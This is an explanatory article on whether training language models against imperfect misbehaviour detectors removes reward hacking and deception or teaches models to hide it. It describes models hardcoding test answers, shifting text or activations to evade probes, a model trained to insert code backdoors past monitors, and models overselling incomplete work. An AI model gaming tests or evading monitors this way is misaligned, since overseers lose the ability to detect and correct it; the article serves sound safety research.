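# Does Training Against an Imperfect Detector Remove Misbehaviour or Hide It?

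## How a detector is used in training, and the two ways to pass it

Developers train large language models partly by trial and error. The model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Graders make mistakes, so a model can sometimes earn a high score by misleading a user or cheating on a task. One remedy is to add a detector, meaning any system that scores a model's output, written reasoning or internal activity for misbehaviour, and to penalise the model whenever the detector flags it. Every detector misses some cases, so a model can pass either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses. AI safety researchers disagree about which result this training tends to produce.

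In coding, for example, a developer may give a model a programming problem and a few tests that its program must pass. If the model can't find a working method, it may write a program that just prints the expected answers, which passes the tests without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means earning the training reward without doing the task as intended. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at competition problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and used 12 further tests per problem, hidden from the model, to check whether its programs worked. In about a fifth of the attempts, the model hardcoded answers, tampered with the tests or took a similar shortcut. A simplified version of this case has 1,000 attempts, of which 200 are hacks and 800 are honest, and a detector that flags most of the 200 hacks.

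### Reward, policy and reference model

Reinforcement learning uses the grader's scores to change the model. Suppose the reward is 1 for a program that passes the visible tests and 0 for one that fails. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model write several programs for the same problem and compares each program's reward with the group's average. If two of eight pass, the average is 0.25, and the update makes those two programs (and others like them) more probable and the six failures less probable. The update changes the policy, which is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. If hacks always pass and honest attempts pass half the time, hacks get an average reward of 1 and honest attempts get 0.5, so training raises the share of hacks even though nobody asked for them.

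Developers usually put a brake on this movement. They keep a reference model, typically a copy from before the reinforcement learning began, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Training then maximises

J = R − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, π the policy, π₀ the reference model and D_KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The charge is the KL penalty, and β is its weight. If one counts each attempt simply as a hack or as honest, a move from 20% hacks to 90% has a divergence of about 1.15 and raises the average reward by 0.35. With β at 0.1, the default that Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, chose for their experiments, the charge comes to about 0.12 and the move pays. With β at 1 it costs more than three times what it earns.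 Optimisation pressure is the name for how far training pushes the policy towards higher reward. It grows with the size of the reward and the length of training, and it shrinks as β rises.

### What a detector reads, and what it misses

Some detectors read text. A monitor, for example, is usually another language model that reads a program, a record of actions or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Other detectors read activations, the numbers that a model's internal units produce as it processes text. These detectors are usually probes, which are small and typically linear classifiers. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary model of three neurons, whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the model processes text about cats. Given new activations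 of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, a probe for cats multiplies each by the matching average and adds the products to get 0.47. It fires if this sum exceeds some threshold.

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector is a larger version of this. They fitted a logistic regression to activations from the middle layer of an eight-billion-parameter model, using 5% of a set of about 65,000 paired truthful and deceptive answers. Probes also take little compute to run. Jiang and colleagues' detector, which combines activations with simple features of the finished files, adds 8 milliseconds per check, because the model has already computed the activations while writing.

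A detector's recall, or true positive rate, is the share of misbehaviour that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest behaviour that it wrongly flags. Changing the threshold to catch more misbehaviour also flags more honest behaviour. Cundy and Gleave report recall of about 91% at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 68% at 0.1%. On the 1,000 coding attempts, this detector would catch 182 hacks at the looser setting and wrongly flag 8 honest programs. At the stricter setting, it would flag almost no honest programs but miss 64 hacks instead of 18.

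The misbehaviours that a detector does not flag make up its blind spot, and which ones it misses matters as much as how many. If the 18 missed hacks were a random draw from the 200, the policy would have nothing to learn from them, since no feature would distinguish them from the hacks that were caught. Real detectors seldom miss at random. Cundy and Gleave found that theirs responded partly to how an answer was phrased, and not only to whether it was false, which gives a policy a feature it could learn.

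### Four uses of a detector

Once developers have a detector they can use it in four ways, which differ in how much information about it reaches the model's weights.

The most direct method is to add a probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and let gradients flow through the probe. Gradients show which way to change each weight in the model to lower the loss. Each update therefore adjusts the weights to lower the probe's score, whether or not the behaviour improves. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay from a company that wants to use knowledge of model internals to steer training, accepts that the naive version of this method teaches a model to fool the probe.

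A developer can instead subtract a penalty from the reward. If the penalty is 2, a flagged program that passes its tests earns 1 − 2 = −1. No gradient passes through the detector, so training receives only a number for each response, and the policy can move towards the blind spot only after it has produced a response that falls there. Jiang and colleagues use their detector this way. Goodfire does too, but its probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so changes in the trained model's own activations cannot lower the score. Whether a penalty is gentler than the gradient method, as one might expect, is an open question. One commenter on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) guesses that it is less gentle, because gradients would break one particular probe, while evasion that a model learns by trial and error might carry over to other probes.

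In preference training, the data are pairs of answers with the better one marked, and a detector can influence training by changing which answer is marked. Cundy and Gleave simulate cheap reviewers who prefer a lie if they fail to notice it, and a detector that sends suspicious answers to a more expensive reviewer. An unnoticed lie beats the truthful answer in about 73% of comparisons, while a lie that the detector catches usually loses. Although the detector isn't used after labelling, the paper acknowledges that the incentive to lie undetected remains, because the best-scoring policy still lies wherever the detector would miss it.

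Finally, a developer can keep the detector out of training and use it only to test the model, as a held-out detector. OpenAI does something close to this with its misalignment monitors. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026), a training sample that triggers a monitor keeps its reward and stays in the run, so the model gains nothing by hiding what it did. The monitors can still influence training slightly through the developer's decisions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes tracking these flags during reinforcement learning and using them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. A developer who drops runs with many flags and keeps runs with few is selecting for models that trigger the detector less often, though far more coarsely than an algorithm that updates the model at every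 step.

### Four outcomes

After training with a penalty, the best outcome is honest behaviour, in which the model tries to solve the problem and sometimes fails. If the model regularly hacked before training, this change is a genuine fix that holds whether or not the detector is in use. Another possible outcome is open misbehaviour, in which the model still hardcodes answers and the detector still flags them.

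The other two outcomes are forms of concealment, also called obfuscation, in which the misbehaviour continues but the detector can no longer distinguish it from honesty. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), a study of coding models trained against deception probes, separates them by what changes. In an obfuscated policy, the text changes so that the model still cheats, but in programs or explanations that the detector scores as honest. With obfuscated activations, the text stays deceptive, but the model's internal activations shift until they no longer trigger the probe. A competent reader, human or machine, could still catch the hack if only the activations have shifted, whereas a change in the text may get past readers as well as probes.

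Obfuscation doesn't require a motive, although the word suggests one. In the example of the 200 hacks, with recall at 91% and a penalty of 2, the 182 flagged hacks each receive a reward of −1. The other 18 each receive 1, twice the average for an honest attempt. The update makes those 18 more probable, and if they share some feature that the policy can reproduce, the next batch will contain more hacks with that feature. After a few hundred such updates, the policy may have moved into the detector's blind spot even if nothing in the model represents the detector or a plan to evade it. Activations can shift even without a detector penalty, and *The Obfuscation Atlas* attributes this to drift in the model's representations during reinforcement learning.

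### Three meanings of "weak"

Much of the argument depends on whether "weak" detectors or "weak" pressure are safe to train with, but "weak" can mean several things that have conflicting effects.

An imperfect detector can have low recall, meaning it misses many hacks. At the stricter threshold, 64 out of 200 hacks go unflagged and earn full reward, instead of 18. Training therefore rewards unflagged hacks more than three times as often, which gives the policy more examples to learn from.

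It can also mean a small penalty. If the penalty is 0.3 instead of 2, a flagged hack that passes still earns 0.7, while an honest attempt earns 0.5. The model would then probably cheat openly, because hiding the hack would add only 0.3 to its reward and being honest would lower it.

Or it can mean little training, whether because the run is short or because a large β holds the policy close to the reference model. A kind of hack that the policy produces once in 10,000 attempts will probably not turn up at all in a run of 1,000 attempts, and training cannot reward what never occurs. In a run of a million it will turn up about a hundred times. (A weak KL penalty, confusingly, makes for strong pressure.)

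So a long training run against a detector with poor recall and a heavy penalty differs greatly from a short run against one with good recall, and evidence that either is safe is little reason to think the other is.

### The question, and why it is open now

Let M be the share of all responses that misbehave, F the part that the detector flags and U the part that it does not, so that M = F + U. In the coding example, F starts at 18.2% and U at 1.8%. A large enough penalty will almost certainly lower F, and if U falls too, the training has worked. If U instead rises to 20% while F falls to zero, the model cheats as much as before, but the detector's recall has dropped from 91% to zero and its readings are the same as they would be for an honest model. U might also end up somewhere in between, for example by staying at 1.8%, which would be a good result for sloppy code and perhaps a bad one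 for sabotage.

One answer is that limited training pressure from a detector that catches most misbehaviour mainly produces honest models, because honesty is easier to learn than concealment. The other is that sustained pressure on any flawed measure eventually selects for what the measure misses. As stated, these answers are compatible. The disagreement is over how much pressure it takes to produce the second result, and whether real training runs apply that much.

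This question has become more pressing because reading a model's text is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from imperfect proxies, that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to improve and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) describes one such tool, built by Anthropic, that translates activations into English. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs in more than 5% of cases that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, though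 the model's written reasoning seldom mentioned a test.

Companies already run detectors of this kind. Activation probes form the first layer of the system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), although frontier reinforcement learning runs skip that layer and go straight to a language-model reviewer. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built probes into their defences against misuse, without addressing whether reinforcement learning would teach a model to evade them. A company that already monitors a model with probes could easily start training on their outputs. Goodfire's plans to do this set off a public dispute in February 2026. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) invoked what critics call "the most forbidden technique", and Nanda answered that nobody yet knows which versions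 of it do harm.

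## The argument that honesty is the cheaper way to pass

A penalty can stop a model from cheating openly, but it doesn't settle what the model does instead. People who expect the replacement to be honest work don't have to assume a perfect detector. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Some honest policy earns nearly as much reward as the misbehaving one.
2. The detector catches most misbehaviour in the form it now takes.
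3. Concealed misbehaviour is rarer in the starting model than honest behaviour, or needs more computation.
4. Training moves the model to the nearest policy that scores well enough.
5. Training ends before it finds the rarer policies.

Training can move a model towards honesty when an honest policy gets a high reward. In the coding example, honest attempts pass half the time, and the effect of training depends on how the failures are spread across problems. If the model can solve each problem on about half its tries, training can raise the honest reward towards 1. But if it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, honest attempts at the rest get no reward. Under GRPO, one undetected hack among seven honest failures would then be the only attempt to score above the group's average, and the update would favour it.

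The detector is meant to make open cheating earn less than honest work. With a penalty of 2, a hack earns 1 − 2r on average, where r is the detector's recall, the fraction of hacks it flags. Honest work therefore earns more once recall passes 25%. But recall describes only the hacks that the model writes now, and a detector that catches 91% of those may catch none of the kinds that the model hasn't tried yet.

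So the argument also needs concealment to be rare or difficult. If undetected hacks were as common at the start as honest solutions, training would reinforce both. Rarity helps only if training is more likely to reach nearby policies than distant ones, and only while the run is short, because a long enough run samples rare responses too. A related claim, that crude deceivers come before sophisticated ones, would give developers time to notice. Someone who thinks real training runs continue long enough to sample rare responses can accept the other four premises and still expect concealment.

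### The path of least resistance

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reduces most of this to one comparison in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda starts from the pessimists' intuition that anything a developer adds to the loss, or does to the model during training, creates pressure for gradient descent to find a way round it. However, gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. If the model can only do well on the task by breaking the intervention, the intervention needs to be very robust. But if the model can also do well by behaving as the developer wants, the intervention "only needs to be more robust than that alternative is dispreferred", which Nanda calls a much lower bar.

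Suppose the wanted behaviour earns the model 0.1 less reward than the unwanted one, and getting round the detector lowers reward by 0.3. The detector is then good enough, even if someone trying to defeat it would find it easy. The same detector fails if the wanted behaviour earns 0.5 less. The argument lacks a way to measure either loss of reward before training. Nanda concedes that such questions are open and wants research to settle them. Nanda also expects these methods to work best at shaping what a model generalises from its data, which is a narrower hope than making deceptive models honest.

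Nanda borrows Goodfire's phrase for this idea, "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients). Goodfire gives the example of a text in which the model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts teaches both arithmetic and pirate speech. A developer who wants only the arithmetic might delete the pirate part from every gradient, but this eventually fails, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire thinks other algorithms can select what a model learns without this problem, and reports some that training has not yet got round in its experiments. The pirate example also shows a limit of Nanda's argument. When fitting the data requires the unwanted behaviour, training has no acceptable alternative to find, so the lower bar no longer applies.

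### Concept ablation fine-tuning

As evidence, Nanda cites concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method that Casademunt, Nanda and four colleagues introduced in 2025. CAFT uses no detector and no penalty. It is meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the standard case, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code starts praising dictators and recommending crimes when users ask about unrelated matters. A model could fit those examples by learning only to write insecure code, or by becoming careless or malicious in general. CAFT is meant to prevent the general change while still letting the model learn the narrow task.

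The developer first finds the directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method subtracts whatever part of the activations lies along those directions:

h′ = h − V Vᵀ h

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, and the columns of V are the unwanted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If h is (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) and the unwanted concept lies entirely on the second unit, h′ is (0.5, 0, 0.2). *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the subtraction applies in both the forward and the backward pass, so the model can't use the concept to predict the training text and gets no gradient through it. Nanda's comparison then applies directly. The model could rebuild the concept along some other direction, but it doesn't have to if the narrow lesson is easier to learn.

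Nanda says only that this "seems to somewhat work", and tests by other researchers support that qualified claim. In the most striking result, Nadaf removed a "persona" subspace from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, throughout fine-tuning. This cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. But it also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The result shows that the subspace matters for misalignment, but not whether a model will learn the acceptable solution when the bad one is blocked, since here it seems to have learned neither.

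Riché and colleagues designed their comparison to avoid this confusion, because a learning rate of zero would also prevent misalignment. Each of their training sets has one trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. In one of the nine set-ups, the data are reckless advice about extreme sports translated into French, and the ideal model learns to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Averaged over the nine, CAFT did worse than the best methods at suppressing the bad trait while keeping the good one, though the uncertainty is wide and the ranking varied considerably between set-ups. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applied CAFT to the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. Removing five directions at the middle layer reduced the biases modestly, and substantial bias remained in every model.

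Another of Nadaf's results supports Goodfire's warning. When Nadaf removed the same subspace from the weight gradients instead of the activations, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% when nothing was removed. The point at which a developer intervenes in the training process can matter as much as finding the right concept.

### The same idea with a penalty

CAFT is some distance from penalising a model whenever a detector fires. A closer test is the method of Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many more interpretable features, to compare an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a misaligned version. They kept 20 features that passed two checks: pushing on the feature made the ordinary model misbehave, and pushing the other way repaired the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the ordinary model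 on bad advice while charging it for moving any of the 20 in the bad direction:

loss = fine-tuning loss + λ · (sum of squared movements in the bad direction)

Movement is measured from a frozen copy of the original model, and the penalty is zero for movement in the harmless direction. In effect, the 20 features are a detector, λ sets the size of the penalty, and gradients flow through the detector into the weights being trained.

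Results from one training pass over 5,900 examples fit the optimistic argument well. Broad misalignment fell by 93% on average across six domains, including finance, law and health, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Penalising 20 random features had no effect. The penalty made the bad solution score worse, so training favoured the acceptable alternative.

When they trained for longer, the misalignment came back, even at high values of λ. The model they examined after its return had made just two passes over the data. Replacing its activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model removed the misalignment, so the signal was still travelling through that layer. A new search there found other features that could steer the model towards misbehaviour, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower in further runs. The original 20 features had missed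 these, and training began to use them after roughly one extra pass over a small dataset. The results support the argument after one pass but count against it after two, so the argument depends heavily on the premise about stopping early. The test was harsh in one respect, since gradients through the detector are the most direct pressure a developer can apply.

### What concealment costs

Most of the dispute is about whether concealment is at a disadvantage to honesty. It can be at a disadvantage because it takes extra reasoning, is improbable at the start of training, or earns less task reward. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

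Hiding a flaw in a program takes extra reasoning, because the model has to write code that works, place the flaw, and make the result look innocent to a reviewer. An honest model only has to write code that works. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post that surveys both sides of the debate, summarises an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert subtle backdoors in code while avoiding detection. The model learned to use its reasoning to do better against either a monitor that read only the final code or one that also read the reasoning. When it faced both monitors at once, it could no longer use reasoning to raise its success rate without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

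That is decent evidence that the right pair of detectors can make concealment require more reasoning than a model can do unobserved. But models will probably need less written reasoning to conceal cheating over time. Sonnet 3.7 is several generations old, and newer models get more done without writing out their reasoning. Some kinds of cheating also don't need a plan. Printing the expected answers is less work than solving the problem, and printing them in a slightly disguised way may be too.

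In reinforcement learning, a behaviour that is rare at the start is at a disadvantage. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove a precise version of this in *RL's Razor*. For rewards of 0 or 1, and under some simplifying conditions, they show that policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among those that always earn the reward. This happens even without a KL penalty, because the model trains on its own samples. In experiments on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot arm, reinforcement learning moved the model less than supervised fine-tuning did for the same performance. The paper studies why reinforcement learning makes models forget less and doesn't address deception, but its theorem is the best support there is for the premise that training converges to the nearest policy.

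It also shows that the nearest policy that always earns the reward is the one you would get by sampling the starting model and discarding every response that doesn't earn it. Suppose the 1,000 coding attempts were all at a single problem, and any program that passed its tests unflagged earned a reward of 1. About 400 honest programs would qualify, along with the 18 hacks that the detector misses. The nearest policy keeps these two groups in their original proportions, so about 96% of its responses are honest and 4% are hacks. Hacking has fallen from 20% of responses to about 4%, which is most of the way to eliminating it. But undetected hacking has more than doubled, from 1.8% of responses, and the detector no longer flags anything.

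Under the theorem, training selects the nearest policy among those with the highest reward, but the optimistic argument assumes it selects the nearest policy that scores well enough. If honesty earns 0.95 and concealment earns 1, training selects concealment, however far away it is, unless training ends early or a KL penalty keeps the model at the honest policy. The KL penalty does little to discourage rare behaviour, because it grows only with the logarithm of rarity. At β = 0.1, moving to a behaviour that is 100 times rarer adds about 4.6 to the divergence and so 0.46 to the penalty, which is less than the extra 0.5 that an undetected hack earns over an honest attempt in the coding example.

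In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave several off-the-shelf models dilemmas where being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of up to $100,000. Asked for an immediate choice, the models preferred the honest option about 80% of the time, and more often if they reasoned first. When the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled the answer again or added noise to the activations, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The researchers think this happens because honesty occupies a larger and more stable region of the model's internal space, so a push in a random direction tends to end there.

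If the same holds during training against a detector, it favours the optimists, because most of what is near a flagged lie would be honest. But the models in this study could choose only between an honest option and a deceptive one. They had no option to tell a lie that looks honest, so the study can't show whether such a lie is nearer than the truth. Another of its results counts against the optimists. Yuan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to read the reasoning of Gemma 27B, cut off before it revealed the decision, and predict the choice. It recognised about 97% of the cases that ended in honesty but only about 53% of those that ended in deception. As a detector, it would have a recall of about 53% at a false positive rate of about 3%, against a model that had never been trained to hide. Even without such training, the reasoning that led to deception often didn't reveal it, at least to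 this reader.

The worse behaviour can be the easier one for a model to learn. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites Soligo and colleagues' explanation of emergent misalignment, which is that becoming bad in general is easier for a model than becoming bad in one narrow way, because it takes a smaller change to the weights and gives a more stable result. Neither outcome is honest, so this doesn't refute the claim about honesty, but it does show that a model can stay near its starting point and still behave badly. Kaczér and colleagues also found that a KL penalty, which should keep a model close to its honest starting point, interfered with learning a harmless arithmetic task that differed from what the model already did. The honest solution to such a task is itself far from the starting model, so a developer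 who raises β to rule out concealment may rule out the solution too.

**Loss of task reward.** Sometimes a model can avoid detection only by misbehaving less effectively, which earns it less reward. Similarly, a saboteur who has to get past several reviewers may manage only sabotage that achieves very little. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* pictures each detector as drawing a boundary around the behaviour it accepts. With enough different detectors, the misbehaviour inside every boundary might shrink to a small region far from where the model starts. The model loses less reward if the detectors share a gap. Josh Levy has made that point about monitors that read the reasoning but never see the actions, since a model can then tidy up its reasoning and earn as much from cheating as before.

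In plain reward hacking, however, honest work usually earns less reward. An undetected hack passes every visible test, while honest work fails whenever the problem is too hard. The optimistic argument holds much better for easy tasks than for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and developers use reinforcement learning largely to extend that ability.

### Changes that cost almost nothing

Some kinds of concealment, such as rewording, seem to have little disadvantage by any of these measures. A detector that responds partly to phrasing, as Cundy and Gleave's did, may miss the same lie in other words. Rewording takes no extra planning and loses no task reward, so the only obstacle is how rare the new phrasing is. If one hack in eleven already has a form that the detector misses, as in the coding example, a model that hacks every time could switch entirely to that form with an extra divergence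 of about 2.4. At β = 0.1, this subtracts 0.24 from the training objective but avoids a penalty of 2. Honesty could still score higher if it gets nearly as much task reward as the hack and was much more common at the start. But that outcome would depend much more on how good the honest alternative is than on the detector's robustness.

Concealment can carry an even smaller penalty if the model changes only its internal representations. If the activations shift but the model writes the same text with the same probabilities, the KL divergence is zero, the tests pass as before, and there are no added reasoning steps. The premise that concealment carries a penalty is therefore false for this form of concealment on all three measures.

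A penalty on the reward might not push the model towards a representation of misbehaviour that the probe misses, because it shifts activations mainly as a side effect. Gradients through the probe do push in that direction, and the model then needs only enough training time to find another representation. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, two passes over the data were enough. The argument that honesty is the easier way to pass is therefore much stronger for penalties on the reward than for gradients through a probe. Even for reward penalties, it depends on how many wordings of the same misbehaviour the detector would miss.

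### All alignment training uses a proxy

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* gives a more general reply to people who would forbid this kind of training outright. It points out that all training applies optimisation pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, such as human ratings or the grades a model gives to answers based on written principles. By convention, developers currently accept this pressure on outputs and distrust it on the chain of thought, and few have applied it to internals. Nanda sees no principled reason to draw the line there, and thinks the right place for it depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

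This answers the claim that optimising an imperfect measure must end in disguised misbehaviour. Developers have been optimising imperfect measures of output for years, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that today's models are still helpful and honest in most contexts. But the same post accepts that current models oversell incomplete work and play down its problems, which are the faults one would expect to survive training with a grader that judges how good the work looks. The charge of a double standard also does not apply to every critic. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to training on human ratings of outputs for the same reason that others object to training on internals.

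Bronson Schoen's more specific reply, in the comments on Nanda's post, is that internals differ because of their place in the causal chain. A developer who has trained on a model's behaviour and doubts the result can check the chain of thought, which is further upstream. If the developer has trained on the chain of thought too, they can check the activations. After training on the activations, there is nothing further upstream to check, and if the bad behaviour seems to have gone, the obvious possibility is that the activations now hide it. This objection is compatible with honesty being the easier way to pass in most runs, but a developer would still need a held-out detector to recognise the exceptions.

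Nanda answers that "internals" covers many different tools. If training defeats a linear probe, a non-linear one may still work, and even if it defeats every probe for one concept, probes for other concepts may be unaffected. Nanda also doubts there is much to lose yet, since Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector and developers' use of interpretability to check finished models is still experimental.

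## The argument that sustained pressure finds the blind spots

Nanda can accept losing one probe because others may still work. Critics of this kind of training think developers stand to lose more than that. They can grant that honesty is often the easier way to pass at first, and still expect a long run to end in concealment if four things are true:

1. Every available detector has a blind spot that contains misbehaviour.
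2. Some of that misbehaviour earns more than honesty does.
3. Training can reach it.
4. The pressure lasts long enough.

The coding example satisfies the first three premises, because the model already writes hacks that the detector misses, and those hacks earn twice as much reward as honest attempts. It leaves open only how long training lasts. Real cases are rarely this clear, and the best-known critics rely on different premises.

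### Three critics and the premises they need

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the version that later authors tend to quote, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for "unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect". The argument assumes little more than that the detector has a blind spot. Yudkowsky agrees with optimists that the training favours some real alignment, but doesn't say how much, so a run that produced 99 parts honesty to one part concealment would fit the argument. The next item on the list adds that a powerful AI searches options its developers never consider. If so, training will find more of the behaviour the detector misses as models improve.

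Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, turned the point into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the techniques they use to analyse that method, because they need that analysis to detect misbehaviour. Yet Mowshowitz also says that fooling the monitor is harder to learn than giving up the hack, so the model stops hacking under a little pressure and learns to fool the monitor under much more. That is nearly the optimists' account of early training, so the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's experiment on penalised reasoning that a remarkably small amount of pressure is already too much.

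The same essay extends the rule to indirect pressure. If developers repair only the loopholes that a monitor reveals, the loopholes it misses stay open, and later models can learn to use them. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it at the time. Indirect pressure should also work much more slowly than a direct penalty, because a choice between two finished models passes on at most one bit of information about the detector.

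In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers for every reduction in the error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but over time they stop writing code that reports errors, and the software fails silently. Nobody has to intend this, because the scheme rewards developers for fewer reported errors, whatever the reason. Wentworth thinks human feedback does the same to AI models, even weak ones, because people systematically overlook some mistakes and training selects for those mistakes. His argument assumes that training can reach these blind spots without any skill or plan on the model's part. On this view, there is little reason to exempt final outputs, as Mowshowitz does.

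A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that such training fixes some problems and hides others, and that it could fix enough to matter. Wentworth answered that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, so safety researchers add nothing by working on them. That may be a good reason to work on something else, but it doesn't address how much of the effect is hiding.

### Byrnes's dilemma

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes an argument against both strong and weak pressure by Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI. Byrnes is discussing models that keep learning indefinitely and are regularly trained against a fixed judge to keep them well behaved. If the optimisation is powerful, he expects the model to find inputs that fool the judge. If it is weak and changes the model only slightly each time, he expects the model's other learning to eventually carry it too far from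 good behaviour for slight corrections to bring it back.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some direct evidence about powerful optimisation. A team at Google DeepMind trained models on rewards from a language-model judge. In every set-up they tried, a single model trained directly on those rewards learned to hack the judge.

Whether weak correction fails depends on how it scales with the amount of misbehaviour. Suppose the model's other learning adds two percentage points of misbehaviour per round. If each correction removes a fifth of all the misbehaviour present, misbehaviour settles at 10%, where the correction removes as much as the other learning adds. But if a strict KL penalty limits each correction to one percentage point, misbehaviour rises by one point every round. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* expresses hope that misbehaviour will level off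 as in the first case, especially if developers use several strong and different detectors.

Even the stable case covers only the misbehaviour that the judge can recognise. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares repeated training to natural selection. Capability training produces new bad behaviours, the detector removes the ones it catches, and the cycle repeats. If every round produces ten new kinds of hack and the detector catches nine, after 20 rounds the model has 20 kinds of hack, all of which the detector misses. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody improves the detector and that nothing else removes the remaining hacks. But it shows that pressure can accumulate over many short runs.

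### Goodhart's law and its four variants

These arguments all apply Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The four ways differ in how much pressure triggers them.

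Regressional Goodhart needs only noise in the measure. Suppose a probe's honesty score is a program's true honesty plus random error. The programs with the best scores will then be partly honest and partly lucky. If both quantities are normally distributed and independent,

expected true gain = gain in score × Var(honesty) / (Var(honesty) + Var(error))

If honesty and the detector's error have equal variances, a program that scores two points above average is, on average, one point more honest. This gap appears even under the weakest pressure, but it only shrinks the benefit, because programs with higher scores are still more honest on average.

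In causal Goodhart, the measure tracks something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, honest programs might tend to be longer than hacks because solving a problem takes more code. A monitor that has learned to score longer programs as more honest would then reward hacks for being longer. Weak pressure can also make hacks longer, since the change is small and ordinary text already varies in length.

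Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves the model outside the range where the measure was accurate. A probe fitted to ordinary programs may give meaningless scores to the strange ones a model writes after very long training. *Embedded Agency* notes that typical outputs stay inside the familiar range, so weak pressure mostly avoids this problem.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that games the measure, such as a model that knows about the detector and chooses its answers to evade it. Whether this happens depends on the model's abilities and aims, so a developer can't rule it out by training only lightly against the detector.

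The causal variant is therefore the main worry for a developer who trains lightly and whose model isn't scheming. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector had this kind of weakness because it responded partly to phrasing.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can be optimised against a flawed measure before the results become misleading. They used GPT-3-era models, so their numbers are dated, but later work has found the same pattern. They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human grading would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.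 They then optimised a language model against one of the proxies and tracked its score from the gold model, which was not used in the optimisation.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score R:

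best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

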